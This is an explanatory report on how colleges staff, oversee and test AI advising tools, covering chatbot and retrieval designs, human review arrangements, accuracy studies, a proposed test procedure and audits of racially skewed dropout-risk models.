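# Staffing and Oversight of AI Advising Tools in Higher Education

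## AI advising tools and the people who run them

Academic advisors help college students choose courses, meet degree requirements and plan their way to graduation. Some are full-time staff, and others are professors who also teach and do research. Many have a large caseload (the number of students per full-time advisor), and colleges have turned to software for part of the work. AI advising tools answer students' questions about courses, requirements or services, draft answers for staff, or flag students who may need help. Some write text with a language model, but many older ones do not, which affects how well findings about one tool apply to another.

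### Facts and relationships

Many of the questions students ask advisors have a definite answer. According to Miami University's *New AI chatbot helps FSB students get quick answers to advising questions* (2025), the business school's advising office gets a large number of emails asking things like "When do I register for classes?", and some students book half an hour to ask one quick question. Questions about deadlines, forms and prerequisites (courses a student must pass before taking another) are of this kind, and anyone who has the relevant official document can check the answer.

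Other questions, such as whether to drop a course, change major or take a term off, can't be answered from a document. The answers depend on the student's money, health, family and hopes, and on how much of that the student is willing to tell. NACADA's *Concept of Academic Advising* (2006), a statement from the advisors' professional association, calls the relationship between advisors and students "fundamental" and treats advising as a form of teaching. Crookston (1972) had already described advising as teaching in *A Developmental View of Academic Advising As Teaching*, which contrasted two styles. A prescriptive advisor acts like a doctor, diagnosing the problem and handing over a remedy. A developmental advisor agrees with the student on who will do what, and teaches the student to make decisions along the way. Crookston accepted that direct answers suit specific problems, but worried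 that the specific problem is too often only a symptom.

That worry makes factual and relational advising harder to separate than they seem. A student who asks for the last day to drop Statistics may also be working nights and failing three courses, and the correct date does nothing about those problems. An advisor meeting the student in person might notice them, but software that receives only the question has very little to go on.

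### One question through four kinds of tool

A hypothetical psychology major in the fall of her third year is choosing spring courses and wants to know whether she needs Statistics before Research Methods. At her college she does, and she needs Research Methods before the senior seminar, which she must pass to graduate. To graduate on time, she has to take Statistics in the spring, Research Methods the next fall and the seminar in her last spring.

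The simplest tool a student might ask is a chatbot that matches questions to approved answers. Staff first build a knowledge base of approved questions, answers and documents. When the student sends a message, the software scores how closely it resembles each stored question and returns the answer to the best match. If she asks about the prerequisites for Research Methods and staff have written an entry on them, she gets the right reply in seconds. If they have not, the closest match may be an entry on which courses satisfy the college's general statistics requirement, which is accurate but does not answer her question. The Hybrid Advising Co-op's *Student Support Powered by Artificial + Human Intelligence* (2024), a playbook by organizations that help high school students get into college, reproduces text exchanges in which the chatbot sent a "related answer" like this and an advisor had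 to step in with a better one.

The University of Central Florida chose a curated knowledge base over generative AI for its chatbot, Knightbot. In UCF's *Enhancing Student Support*, Brooks Pingston, who managed the project, says the university preferred this design because campus experts vet every answer, which he says means "no misinformation". Vetting does prevent invented text, since the software can only use sentences that staff have approved. But the chatbot can still match a question to the wrong entry, or give an answer that nobody updated after the rules changed.

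A language model is software trained on a very large body of text to produce new sentences. On its own it has no access to a particular college's current rules, and it may hallucinate, or produce a fluent statement that is false or has no source. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Staff load the catalog, the handbook and policy pages into the system, which cuts them into passages and typically turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the student asks her question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages closest to it in meaning, and gives them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. If the search returns the current catalog entry for Research Methods, she reads that she must take Statistics first, perhaps with a link to the entry. If it returns an old catalog, or the entry for a graduate course with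 the same name, the answer will be just as fluent but may be wrong.

*Enhancing Academic Advising with AI Chatbots* (Shah, Yarger and Gamrat, 2025) presents Penn State's Nittany Advisor, which handles questions about course requirements, prerequisites and policies, and suggests talking to a person about more complex ones. *Scaling Advising* (Blackwell and Shirkey, 2026) describes an assistant at the University of South Carolina that cites its sources and defers high-risk requests to advisors. The questions such a system can answer depend on the records it can access. In spring 2026, Syracuse University launched Clementine, a class-search assistant built on the language model Claude. According to the university's *Clementine Takes On Registration Season* (2026), it has the full course catalog but is not yet linked to degree audits, which record the requirements each student has met. Students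 kept asking it whether a course would count toward their major, a factual question that the catalog alone cannot answer.

A drafting tool puts an advisor between the language model and the student. Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *AdvisorX*, built a prototype at a private US university that shows the steps:

1. The student sends her question through a chat program. The software picks out academic details such as her degree program, stores them in a profile, and rewrites the question so that it makes sense without the earlier messages. It filters out questions that have nothing to do with advising.
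2. It gathers material. It can search the university's documents, query a course database, search the web when university sources fall short, or ask the student for a missing detail.
3. It writes a draft, and a further step checks the draft for hallucinations and for proper citations.
4. The advisor receives the draft with a one-line summary, a list of sources with page numbers or links, and, where something is missing, a note that only the advisor sees. The advisor edits or approves it and copies it into the chat.

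Our student may not notice any difference, except that the answer comes when her advisor gets to it. (In AdvisorX the advisor can also see the date of any stored detail about her, in case she has changed programs since.)

Risk-alert tools notify an advisor, without being asked, when a rule or statistical model marks a student as likely to fail or leave. A rule triggers an alert when a set condition holds. At the University of Arizona's online program, these conditions include a declining grade average, a negative early progress report and a hold on enrollment, according to the university's *How the U of A is Pioneering Agentic AI*. A statistical model uses past students' records to score each current student, and the alert goes out when the score crosses a threshold. Staff can also choose the weights in a score by hand. College Advising Corps, one of the organizations in the Hybrid Advising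 Co-op, combined factors such as grades, family income and whether a student had applied for financial aid into a score for deciding who needed more support.

If the psychology student never asks about Statistics and leaves it out of her spring schedule, probably no alert is sent, because her grades are fine, unless somebody has written a rule for missing prerequisites. If she instead fails a midterm and appears on her advisor's list, the advisor has a forecast and perhaps the reasons for it, but still has to find out what is wrong. An advisor can check a prerequisite against the catalog in a minute, but nothing on file will confirm or refute a forecast that a student is going to leave.

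Some colleges are also trying agents, systems that carry out steps in other software as well as produce text. In the Arizona pilot, which began in early 2025, an agent pulls together a student's history from three systems, drafts an outreach email for a staff coach to review and send, and logs the exchange in the university's database of student contacts. It can write to that database but can only read the enrollment records and the course platform, because an agent with wider permissions could enter its mistakes into those systems. Agents in higher education are still in a trial phase, according to Government Technology's *AI Agents in Education*.

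### Three forms of oversight

Human oversight means that people watch for a system's errors and have the power to step in. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues say overseers should catch problems such as malfunctions and violations of rights, including discriminatory decisions. General guides classify oversight by how closely a person is involved in each decision. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* distinguishes between approving every decision before it takes effect, monitoring the system in real time, and steering how an organization uses the system over the long run. Advising offices mostly rely on three more specific arrangements.

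In prior review, a person checks each AI draft before the student sees it, as in AdvisorX. This takes the most staff time, because someone must read every message and a careful reviewer also opens the source. It also depends on the reviewer knowing the rules. Professors who advise often have limited training in institutional policy, as Jiang and colleagues point out, so a professor approving a draft about prerequisites may be no surer of them than the student.

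With escalation, the tool answers students on its own and passes to a person what it cannot or should not handle. A student's request, a question with no good match, or a sensitive topic can trigger the handoff. Miami University set its chatbot to give an exact answer from the advising website or else refer the student to the office. Cory Duchesneau, the assistant director who worked on it, said he preferred that to "the closest answer". Knightbot connects students who text about pressing concerns with well-being and safety staff, including the campus police. Staff have to decide in advance which topics a person should handle, and be available when the handoff comes. The Hybrid Advising Co-op recommends written policies for messages that show distress, since the advisor who receives one may have no training in mental health. Escalation is weakest when the tool gives a confident wrong answer.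 If it tells the psychology student that Statistics can wait, no handoff takes place because nothing in the conversation looks like a failure.

Sampling review is the form that could catch that error, though late. Staff check a share of past conversations for mistakes, then correct the knowledge base or the tool's instructions. Technolutions, a vendor whose software includes chatbots, advises customers to look for repeated questions, unclear answers and missing information. The work requires regular hours, someone who knows the right answers, and authority to change the content. Indiana State University's chatbot automatically sends conversations in which it could not answer to the technology office, which expects most of them to lead to a new or edited help article, according to the university's *Chatbot Review Stumped Conversations*. This fills gaps in the knowledge base but would miss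 a student who got a clear, wrong answer and logged off satisfied, so a sample also needs to include conversations that seemed to go well.

Offices can combine or reverse these arrangements. At Let's Get Ready, another member of the Co-op, coaches answer every text while chatbot software scans the messages in the background and escalates safety concerns.

### When people accept a wrong answer

Oversight works only if the overseer checks the tool's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, distinguish two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice. For example, the advisor reads a draft telling the psychology student that Statistics can wait, sees a tidy list of sources, and approves it without opening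 the catalog entry. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. For example, the advisor looks only at students with risk alerts and never notices that this student has left a required course out of her schedule. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, treat automation bias together with complacency, in which a person busy with other tasks monitors a machine too little. An advisor reviewing a queue of drafts between appointments is in roughly that position.

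Selective adherence, a different failing, means following a machine's advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. An advisor might act on a risk alert about a student from a group he expects to struggle, but dismiss the same alert about a student who reminds him of himself. The two students could then get unequal help even if the tool scored them identically.

An accountability gap exists when a harmful error occurs and no person or body clearly has to answer for it. In the prerequisite example, the student follows the advice and skips Statistics in the spring, so the registration system blocks her from Research Methods in the fall. She takes Statistics that fall, Research Methods the following spring and the seminar the fall after that, and graduates a term late. The vendor can blame the old catalog page that the college loaded. The technology office can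 blame the department that left the page online, and the department can blame the advisor, if one approved the draft. The advisor can blame the student, since NACADA lists taking responsibility for degree requirements among the things that advising should teach.

Advisors and students disagreed about who was responsible for a decision before advising used any software. Crookston observed that the prescriptive advisor thinks his duty largely ends once he has given the advice, while the student thinks the decision was the advisor's and blames him if it turns out badly. AI tools add more parties to this disagreement. Having a person review each message before it is sent at least attaches a named person to it, though it is fair to ask how much blame a reviewer deserves after thirty seconds with each draft. Writers on AI use the term "meaningful human control" for what is missing in such a case.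 *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents the concept as concerning how much influence a person should have over an action and how aware of it that person should be. Clicking "approve" does not by itself satisfy either condition.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of answers | How often one version of a tool errs on a chosen set of questions | Whether students ask those questions, or act on the errors |
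| Audits of risk models | How well forecasts fit what happened to past students, and for which groups they fail | Whether an alert helps anyone |
| Laboratory experiments | What makes people accept wrong advice, with other causes held fixed | Whether working advisors behave the same way with their own students |
| Randomized trials | Whether a program changed grades, enrollment or graduation | Which part of the program did it |
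| Surveys | What advisors and students believe and report | What they do |
| Campus reports | How an office runs a tool day to day | Whether the tool caused the results that the office reports |
| Legal texts | Who has which duties | Whether colleges meet them, and whether meeting them prevents harm |

Campus reports need the most care on cause and effect. UCF, for example, compares enrollment among students who replied to Knightbot's messages with enrollment among those who did not, but students who answer a text about registration may well have been more likely to register anyway. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the messages, so the two groups differ on average only in whether they were sent them.

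Trials are slow, however, and much of the strongest evidence concerns risk scores and chatbots with approved answers, which predate today's language models. Those results apply best to newer tools when the mechanism is the same, as with a reminder that reaches a student before a deadline. They are little help in estimating how often a language model will get a prerequisite wrong.

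## Tests of answer accuracy and advisor review before launch

A college can check how often an AI advising tool gets a prerequisite wrong by asking it questions whose answers staff already know and counting the mistakes. Researchers have published several such tests, most with fewer than a hundred questions. Some measure something related to accuracy instead, such as whether the software found a relevant page or whether students liked the answer. Every tool in this section uses a language model to write its answers.

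### Eight advisors and a drafting tool

The drafting prototype AdvisorX first appeared as *AdvisingWise*, which Jiang, Haroon and colleagues (2025) tested on master's-level computer science advising at their own university. The 2026 paper contains a different evaluation, so the figures here come only from the 2025 version.

Like AdvisorX, the 2025 version interprets the question, gathers material, and drafts an answer for the advisor to review. It searches for material in at most four rounds, always starting with the college's own documents. A larger model than the one used in the first two steps writes the draft. As in AdvisorX, each answer comes with a summary, a list of sources and, if something is missing, a private note to the advisor.

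To check accuracy, the researchers had a language model write 100 questions on topics that experts said students often ask about. They drew 20 of these, favoring common topics and questions that the handbook answers. One advising expert scored each reply from 1 (mostly or entirely wrong) to 5 (fully consistent with the handbook) but could not judge one of them. Of the other 19, 16 (84%) scored 4 or 5. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60% to 97%, and the sample leaned toward questions the tool was likely to get right.

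The three low scores came from different failures. The tool wrongly classed one question as off topic and refused to answer it. On another, it reported only that the handbook had no explicit guidance. On a question that the handbook did not cover, it gave misleading information while admitting that it was unsure. Jiang and colleagues reasonably attribute the two unhelpful replies to caution, but the expert gave each of them a 1 and the misleading reply a 2. For protecting students, these scores are in the wrong order, because a student who gets a refusal emails her advisor, while a student who gets a misleading reply may act on it even if the tool says it is unsure.

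The researchers also tested whether the repeated searching helped. They had GPT-4o compare the tool's answers with those of a plain retrieval system that searched once, using the 16 questions on which the tool had scored well. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and its verdict changed on four. Of the 12 consistent verdicts, six favored the full system, two favored the plain one and four were ties. A six-to-two split could easily be chance, and leaving out the questions that the tool got wrong biases the comparison in its favor.

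Eight advisors from the computer science department, four staff members and four professors, then tried the tool in sessions of about an hour. Each reviewed and rated drafts for four prepared questions. Some advisors, especially the professors, did not know university policy well, so the ratings measure how much they trusted a draft, which Jiang and colleagues call perceived accuracy.

| Type of question | Question | Perceived accuracy | Willingness to delegate |
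|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer in the handbook | Do master's students get credit for a co-op (a work placement)? | All eight found the draft highly accurate | Seven willing, one neutral |
| Indirect answer | What should I do next if I get a C+ in Networks? | Divided, with scores from 1 upward | Most neutral or opposed |
| No answer in the handbook | Can I switch a course from audit to credit after the semester starts? | Most trusted the draft because it admitted the gap | Five willing |
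| Student-specific | Which core competency areas have I not met yet? | Mostly 4 or 5, with one 2 | Five willing |

Reviewers disagreed about the C+ question partly because of the draft's wording. The handbook gave no explicit answer, so the draft used words like "may". One staff advisor treated this uncertainty as incorrect information and scored the draft 1. A professor complained that the hedging made the summary "sort of useless" but still scored its accuracy 4.

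Most advisors would not let the tool answer the question about a C+ in a core course. Such a grade can put a student's whole program at risk, and the advisors wanted to talk to the student. According to Jiang and colleagues, these concerns mattered more than the quality of the draft. One advisor suggested that the tool should just offer a link to contact the advisor, and another found its tone too flat. A professor said they would first make sure the student was okay, since illness or feeling overwhelmed might lie behind the grade. The same professor worried that undergraduates only talk to advisors because they have routine questions, so even correct automatic answers could reduce that contact. That worry is untested, and an accuracy score can't measure the effect.

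The advisors disagreed about the format too. One staff advisor loved the private notes about gaps, but two professors called them repetitive, and one of the two said reading them wasted time. Most wanted the summary moved to the top, because students might read nothing else. By the end, four of the eight said their concerns about AI in advising had eased, and two said theirs had not. All eight work in one department, and some pointed out that master's requirements are more standard than undergraduate ones.

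### Does checking drafts save time?

Before trying the tool, one professor in the study said that even a bot that was right 99% of the time would fail, because "that 1% is going to make it completely useless for me." Dealing with the one bad answer, the professor said, would take more time than the other answers saved. The same professor gave chatbots the top score for usefulness in advising, but only if students used them directly, with a disclaimer and without advisors' involvement.

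Jiang and colleagues collected ratings and comments but did not compare how long advisors took with and without drafts, so their study does not show whether drafts save time. If an advisor needs *w* minutes to answer a question from scratch and *c* minutes to check a draft, and has to start over on a share *r* of the drafts, then using the tool takes an average of *c* + *rw* minutes per question. It saves time only when *c* is less than (1 − *r*)*w*.

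Having a tool draft answers for advisors to review saves time on questions that are slow to look up and quick to verify. If an answer takes ten minutes to find in the handbook, a draft takes two minutes to check, and 16% of drafts must be redone (the share of low scores in the expert's test), the average time falls from ten minutes to 3.6. Drafting doesn't help with a question like the add deadline, which one staff advisor said takes 30 seconds to answer, because nobody can open a source and compare it with a draft much faster than that. A reviewer who does save time on such a question has probably stopped checking. The same advisor noted that easy questions add up when a hundred people send them, but for those a tool that answers students directly makes more sense than one that queues a hundred drafts for review.

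Professors who don't know the rules well would save the most time searching, but they would also have to open the source every time. Experiments on how people accept machine advice could test whether busy reviewers keep checking the source.

### When advice has no single right answer

A test can check an AI tool's answers about prerequisites for accuracy, but advice on choosing a major has no correct answer to check against. Lekan and Pardos (2025), in *AI-Augmented Advising*, surveyed 33 first- and second-year students at UC Berkeley who had not declared a major, asking about their favorite and least favorite classes, their interests and the careers they were considering. The researchers gave the students' answers to a 2023 version of GPT-4, along with the names of 111 majors, and asked it to recommend one and explain why. Then 25 professional advisors, each assigned one or two of the students,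 recommended a major themselves and rated GPT-4's advice.

GPT-4 and the advisor chose the same major for 11 of the 33 students. Some mismatches were close, such as Environmental Science and Environmental Engineering Science, but others were not. For one student, the advisor chose English and GPT-4 chose Astrophysics. The advisors still rated GPT-4's recommendations and reasoning 4.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and its answers to the students' own questions 3.8.

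The 33% match rate can't be read as an accuracy score because each student had only one advisor, so the study doesn't show how often two advisors would have agreed. GPT-4 would be nearly as good a match as a colleague if two advisors agreed on 40% of students, but far worse if they agreed on 80%. A college that tests a tool on questions of judgment needs at least two advisors on every case, so it can compare how often the tool agrees with an advisor to how often advisors agree with each other.

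When Lekan and Pardos added each student's gender, ethnicity and whether a parent had worked in science or technology, GPT-4 still matched the advisors on 11 students, but its recommendation changed for ten of the 33. For one African-American woman it changed from History to African American Studies, while her advisor had picked Political Science. Running the same case twice with different demographic details takes little work, and it catches a fairness problem that an average score doesn't show.

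The advisors' written comments were consistent with what the eight advisors in the drafting study said. In nine of the 33 responses, advisors called the advice reductive or lacking in nuance, and in nine they wanted the software to ask questions before recommending anything. One advisor praised the suggestion of bioengineering, which they had not considered because it was on another school's list of majors. Advisors agreed with GPT-4 slightly more often when they saw its choice first (6 of 16 cases against 5 of 17), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

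### Tools that answer students directly

Accuracy matters more when no advisor reads the answer first, and the largest of these tests produced the most worrying figure. At Korea University's college of informatics, the right answer to a question about requirements depends on the student's department, year of admission and type of major. In *hoBIT*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the college's chatbot, which had matched questions to approved answers, as a retrieval system. The new version labels each passage with the students it applies to, asks the student only for the details that the question requires, and discards passages that conflict with those details.

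The researchers tested the new system on 1,800 questions that a language model helped write, with guidance from the academic affairs office and the old chatbot's logs. Two language models graded whether each answer was correct and based on the right source. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, had also written the answers. The system averaged 0.625 out of 1 when it had to ask for the student's details and 0.676 when the researchers supplied them all. Ordinary retrieval systems that were not given these details scored between 0.29 and 0.43, so asking for them helped considerably.

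With full details, though, the search put the right source among its top ten passages 98% of the time, and the score was still only 0.676. Much of the remaining error must arise after the search, either when the model reads the passages and writes its answer or in the grading, which is also done by language models. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one would probably write better answers, but the test doesn't measure how much better.

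Students still preferred the new system in a blind comparison. Forty-eight students from the college each judged ten pairs of answers, one from the new system and one from a plain retrieval system, and chose the new one 354 times to 61, excluding ties. That is good evidence that it beats plain retrieval on these questions, but much weaker evidence that its answers are right, because students who ask about a graduation rule are unlikely to know it well enough to spot a mistake. Pilots that rely on satisfaction have the same limitation. In *Design and Evaluation of an AI Academic Advisor*, 20 students explored a retrieval-based tool and then filled in a usability survey. They valued its speed, and some noticed that it struggled with complex questions.

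At the University of South Carolina, Torkian and Zhou (2026), in *Carolina Guide*, tested a policy assistant on 90 questions covering six departments. An advisor with more than five years' experience scored the ten passages that the software retrieved for each question from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (highly relevant). For 89 of the 90 questions, at least one passage scored 2 or better. This is the study's headline figure of 98.9%, which measures the search rather than the accuracy of the answers. Only 12 questions (13.3%) had a passage that scored 3. Torkian and Zhou attribute this to a scarcity of passages that answer a question fully, which is plausible with just 16 policy documents. The model therefore usually had to put together an answer from partial material, which leaves more room for error.

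They checked the answers themselves on a smaller scale. Two reviewers found unsupported claims in two of 20 answers written with no citation requirement, and none in another 20 for which the software had to cite at least one source. The researchers also sent 30 messages to test the tool's limits. It refused 12 of the 14 that it should have refused, including all five requests to recommend courses and all three involving personal information. It failed to refuse an invitation to speculate and a question about the Aiken campus, which it answered with content from the Columbia campus. It answered 14 of 15 harmless questions. Torkian and Zhou acknowledge that they developed the questions while tuning the system, which tends to inflate its results, and that they worked at a single university.

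Tests with newer models exist but are small. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a 43-question test for a mobile assistant on university policies such as exam deferral. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, receive the same retrieved passages, so any difference in scores comes from how the model reads and writes. Three raters score every answer from 0 to 2, once for correctness and once for whether the passages support it. This is a sensible way to choose a model, but a college would still have to test the search separately because this comparison would not reveal faults in it.

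Good scores for the underlying model can't replace a test of the finished tool. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) compared a university's customized chatbot with ChatGPT, both running GPT-4o, on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a general benchmark built around common misconceptions. The campus chatbot gave false answers to 25 questions and ChatGPT to 19. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the questions weren't about advising, but the result gives no reason to assume that a campus version is safer.

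### A test procedure

Each of these studies covers part of what a college needs before students rely on an answering tool. Together, with some additions, they suggest a procedure that a mid-sized advising office could complete in a few weeks.

1. **Freeze the version.** Staff record the model, its instructions and the loaded documents, and test exactly that combination. Torkian and Zhou name GPT-4 Turbo as the model that writes Carolina Guide's answers but ran their experiments on GPT-4o-mini, and results for one need not hold for the other.
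2. **Draw questions from real logs.** The office takes about 300 questions at random from emails and chats, removes names and student numbers, and leaves the students' own wording alone, with its misspellings and missing details. Where a question makes sense only as a follow-up, the earlier messages go in too. *Marcel* (2025), which presents a chatbot for university applicants, reports that follow-up questions often lacked the context of earlier messages, so that the search returned irrelevant documents. Whoever tunes the tool should never see these 300 questions.
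3. **Write a separate set of hard cases.** Some should have answers that changed recently, with last year's catalog still among the documents, to see which rule the tool gives. Others should have no answer in any document. *Marcel* scores answerable and unanswerable questions separately, and that is worth copying, because a tool that refuses everything would do perfectly on the unanswerable ones. The set also needs questions whose answer depends on the student's program, and requests that the tool ought to refuse.
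4. **Include disclosures.** A test message might ask for the last day to drop Statistics and mention in passing that the student has stopped eating or can't pay rent. The right response is a handoff to a person. A correct date with no handoff counts as a failure.
5. **Write the right answers first.** Someone who knows the rules writes each answer, with its source, before anyone runs the tool. Otherwise a fluent reply can persuade the writer that it is what the catalog meant.
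6. **Use two expert raters.** They work separately, and a third person settles disagreements.
7. **Fix the pass mark in writing** before anyone sees a result, along with who has the authority to stop the launch.

Only the random questions can be used to estimate how often students would get a wrong answer, because the office chose the hard cases to be difficult. Combining the two sets produces an error rate with no clear meaning.

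The drafting study relied on one expert, and for one question in 20 that expert did not know the answer. Adding a second rater shows how much a score depends on who gave it. Simple agreement overstates the raters' consistency, since two people who each mark most answers correct will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Suppose two raters agree on 285 of 300 answers, or 95%, and each marks 10% of the answers wrong. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is then 0.13 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72, which is decent but much less impressive than 95%. When kappa is low, the likely cause is an ambiguous rule, which the office should clarify before launch.

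Raters need to record what kind of error they found. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (Daitx, 2025) proposes grading answers to study-abroad advising questions as correct, partial or wrong, and scoring hallucination separately, because an otherwise helpful answer can include an unsupported claim. Raters of advising tools should also rate each answer for harm.

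| Harm | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | The tool tells the psychology major that Statistics can wait, or misses a message about self-harm | 10 |
| Moderate | It sends a student to the wrong office two weeks before a deadline | 3 |
| Minor | It gives the right answer with an old room number | 1 |
| Needless refusal | It declines a question that the catalog answers | 0.5 |

A tool that makes 12 minor errors scores 12 points and one that makes two severe errors scores 20, so the second ranks worse despite making fewer errors. Even with weights, a tool can make a severe error and still pass if it answers enough other questions well. A pass mark should therefore have two parts, for example no severe errors and no more than 30 points in 300 questions. If the tool fails, staff can fix it, but they then have to retest it with new questions, because the old ones no longer test it fairly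 once staff have used them to fix it.

For a drafting tool, the office should also time its advisors on a set of questions, half with drafts and half without. This test would take an afternoon and would settle the professor's objection for that office.

### What a perfect score leaves open

A tool that answers all 300 random questions correctly could still have an error rate above zero, because the sample may have missed questions it gets wrong. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. If the tool errs on a share *p* of all questions, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099. A tool with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in more than 95% of such tests. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same bound.

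In 9,000 conversations with one question each, an error rate of 1% means 90 wrong answers. The true number may be much smaller, but the test can't rule out 90. The same calculation for other sizes shows how little a short test can promise:

| Questions answered with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong answers in 9,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 1,250 |
| 43 | 6.7% | 610 |
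| 90 | 3.3% | 290 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 |

Torkian and Zhou's reviewers found no unsupported claims in 20 cited answers, a result that is compatible with a problem in one answer out of seven. The highest plausible error rate rises when a test finds errors. One error in 300 answers leaves a rate of 1.6% plausible, or about 140 wrong answers in 9,000, and three errors leave 2.6% plausible, or about 230. Comparing two versions of a tool takes more questions. Torkian and Zhou estimate that they would have needed about 600 to reliably detect differences of one or two percentage points.

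The calculation assumes that the questions are drawn independently from what students ask. Kim and colleagues' 1,800 questions cover 60 student profiles, ten topics and three phrasings. Those numbers multiply to exactly 1,800, which suggests that every profile was tested on every topic in all three phrasings. If the tool has one rule wrong for one profile, it will probably fail all three phrasings, so the test provides less information than 1,800 independent questions would. Real logs can have the same problem in registration week, when half the messages are about one deadline. The calculation also assumes that the raters judged the answers correctly, and its result applies only until the catalog changes.

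Rare errors are the hardest to find with randomly chosen test questions. If the tool mishandles one message in a thousand, a random set of 300 questions has only about a 26% chance of including one. A college that worries about a particular rare failure, like a missed disclosure of self-harm, has to write dozens of such messages and test the tool on them. It also has to keep checking conversations after launch for kinds of messages that nobody thought to write.

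## Audits of models that predict which students will drop out

An advisor has nothing on file to check a risk alert against, and even one student's eventual outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast of, say, a 40% chance of leaving was accurate. Auditors therefore compare the forecasts for whole classes of past students with what happened. The tools in this section are all statistical models that produce scores, not text.

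### From old records to alerts

A developer builds a risk model from the records of students who have already graduated or left. Each record pairs what the institution knew about the student at some date, such as grades, absences and family income, with whether the student graduated. Software looks for the combination of these features that best separates students who graduated from those who left, then applies it to current students.

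Models that predict dropout learn from earlier classes because it takes years to find out who graduates. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) predicted how likely the state's public middle school students were to finish high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 learned from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Navigate, EAB's advising software for universities, also learns from past students. Todd Feathers of the news outlet The Markup reported that its models used two to ten or more years of data on each client's own students.

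In the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 means that 60% of earlier students with very similar data graduated on time.

Someone then has to choose a cut-off, the score at which a student gets an alert. Wisconsin set it at 78.5 and allowed for a margin of error, which was about three points for most students. A student was high risk if her score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if her score minus the margin was above it, and moderate risk in between. The department picked 78.5 to balance the number of students in each category, not because risk changes sharply there, and schools could use their own cut-off.

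Every cut-off for an alert produces two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert about a student who would have stayed, and a missed case is a student who leaves without an alert. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed cases but adds false alarms.

In Wisconsin, about 11% of students were labeled high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. Fewer than 70% of the high-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and nearly 97% of the low-risk group. The labels therefore separated students well, but more than six in ten high-risk students still graduated on time. Based on the rounded figures, only about half of the students who did not graduate on time had been labeled high-risk. Some of the apparent false alarms may be successes, because the data do not distinguish students who graduated after an alert led to help from those who never needed help.

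### Race as an input at four universities

In December 2020, Feathers asked Texas A&M for its students' aggregate risk scores, broken down by race, gender, major and grade average, and by combinations of these (Feathers, 2020, *Texas A&M EAB data request*). He attached a similar report from the University of Houston to show how easily staff could compile one.

The Markup's *The Rise—and the Recurring Bias—of Risk Assessment Algorithms* (2021) reports that, according to records from Texas A&M, Houston, Massachusetts Amherst and Wisconsin–Milwaukee, EAB's Navigate software rated Black students high risk at up to four times the rate of White students. The universities used race as a predictor, in some cases a "high impact" one. Three of the four told The Markup that they did not know exactly how EAB's models weighed race. An EAB executive replied that universities choose their own variables,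 and that the option to include race was meant to highlight disparities and push schools to act on them.

The disparity mattered more because of what the software showed advisors. It opened with a high, moderate or low risk rating for the student's current major, and a function called Major Explorer then showed how the risk would fall in a different one. Faculty and advisors rarely got training in reading the scores. Experts interviewed by the outlet expected the combination to push Black students out of science and mathematics.

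Responses to The Markup's investigation varied, according to its article *Texas A&M Drops “Race” from Student Risk Algorithm Following Markup Investigation* (2021). Texas A&M removed the scores from advisors' dashboards and asked EAB for models that don't use race. The University of Houston made no changes. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, one professor found that the scores had apparently disappeared for some users, but another could still see them. EAB said it was reviewing the use of demographic data with its clients.

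The investigation is strong evidence about what went into the models and how little the users knew. It is weaker evidence on accuracy, because the rate of high-risk labels does not show how many of those students later left. Removing race probably changes less than it seems to, because a model can infer race from zip code, high school and family income together, as Iris Palmer of the think tank New America pointed out. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2023) reviews two earlier studies that support her. Leaving race and similar attributes out of dropout models barely changed their accuracy at a large research university or at Virginia's community colleges, and at the university the racial gaps largely remained. Texas A&M probably did more by taking the scores off the dashboard than by removing race.

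### Unequal errors, and what they mean

Gándara and colleagues built their own models, so they could compare forecasts with outcomes. They used a national survey that followed people who were in tenth grade in 2002. The sample had 15,244 students, according to the American Educational Research Association's press release *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*. The models used grades, test scores, family background and features of the high school to predict which students who attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school.

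Gándara and Anahideh (2025), in *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, found that among students who graduated, the model had wrongly predicted failure for 21% of Hispanic and 20% of Black students, against 12% of White and 6% of Asian students. The paper calls these errors "false negatives" because it counts graduating as the positive result, but for an advising office they are false alarms. Among students who did not graduate, the model had given White students a 61% chance of success and Asian students 68%, but Black students 39% and Hispanic students 32%. Overestimating White and Asian students' chances would lead an advising office to miss some who need help.

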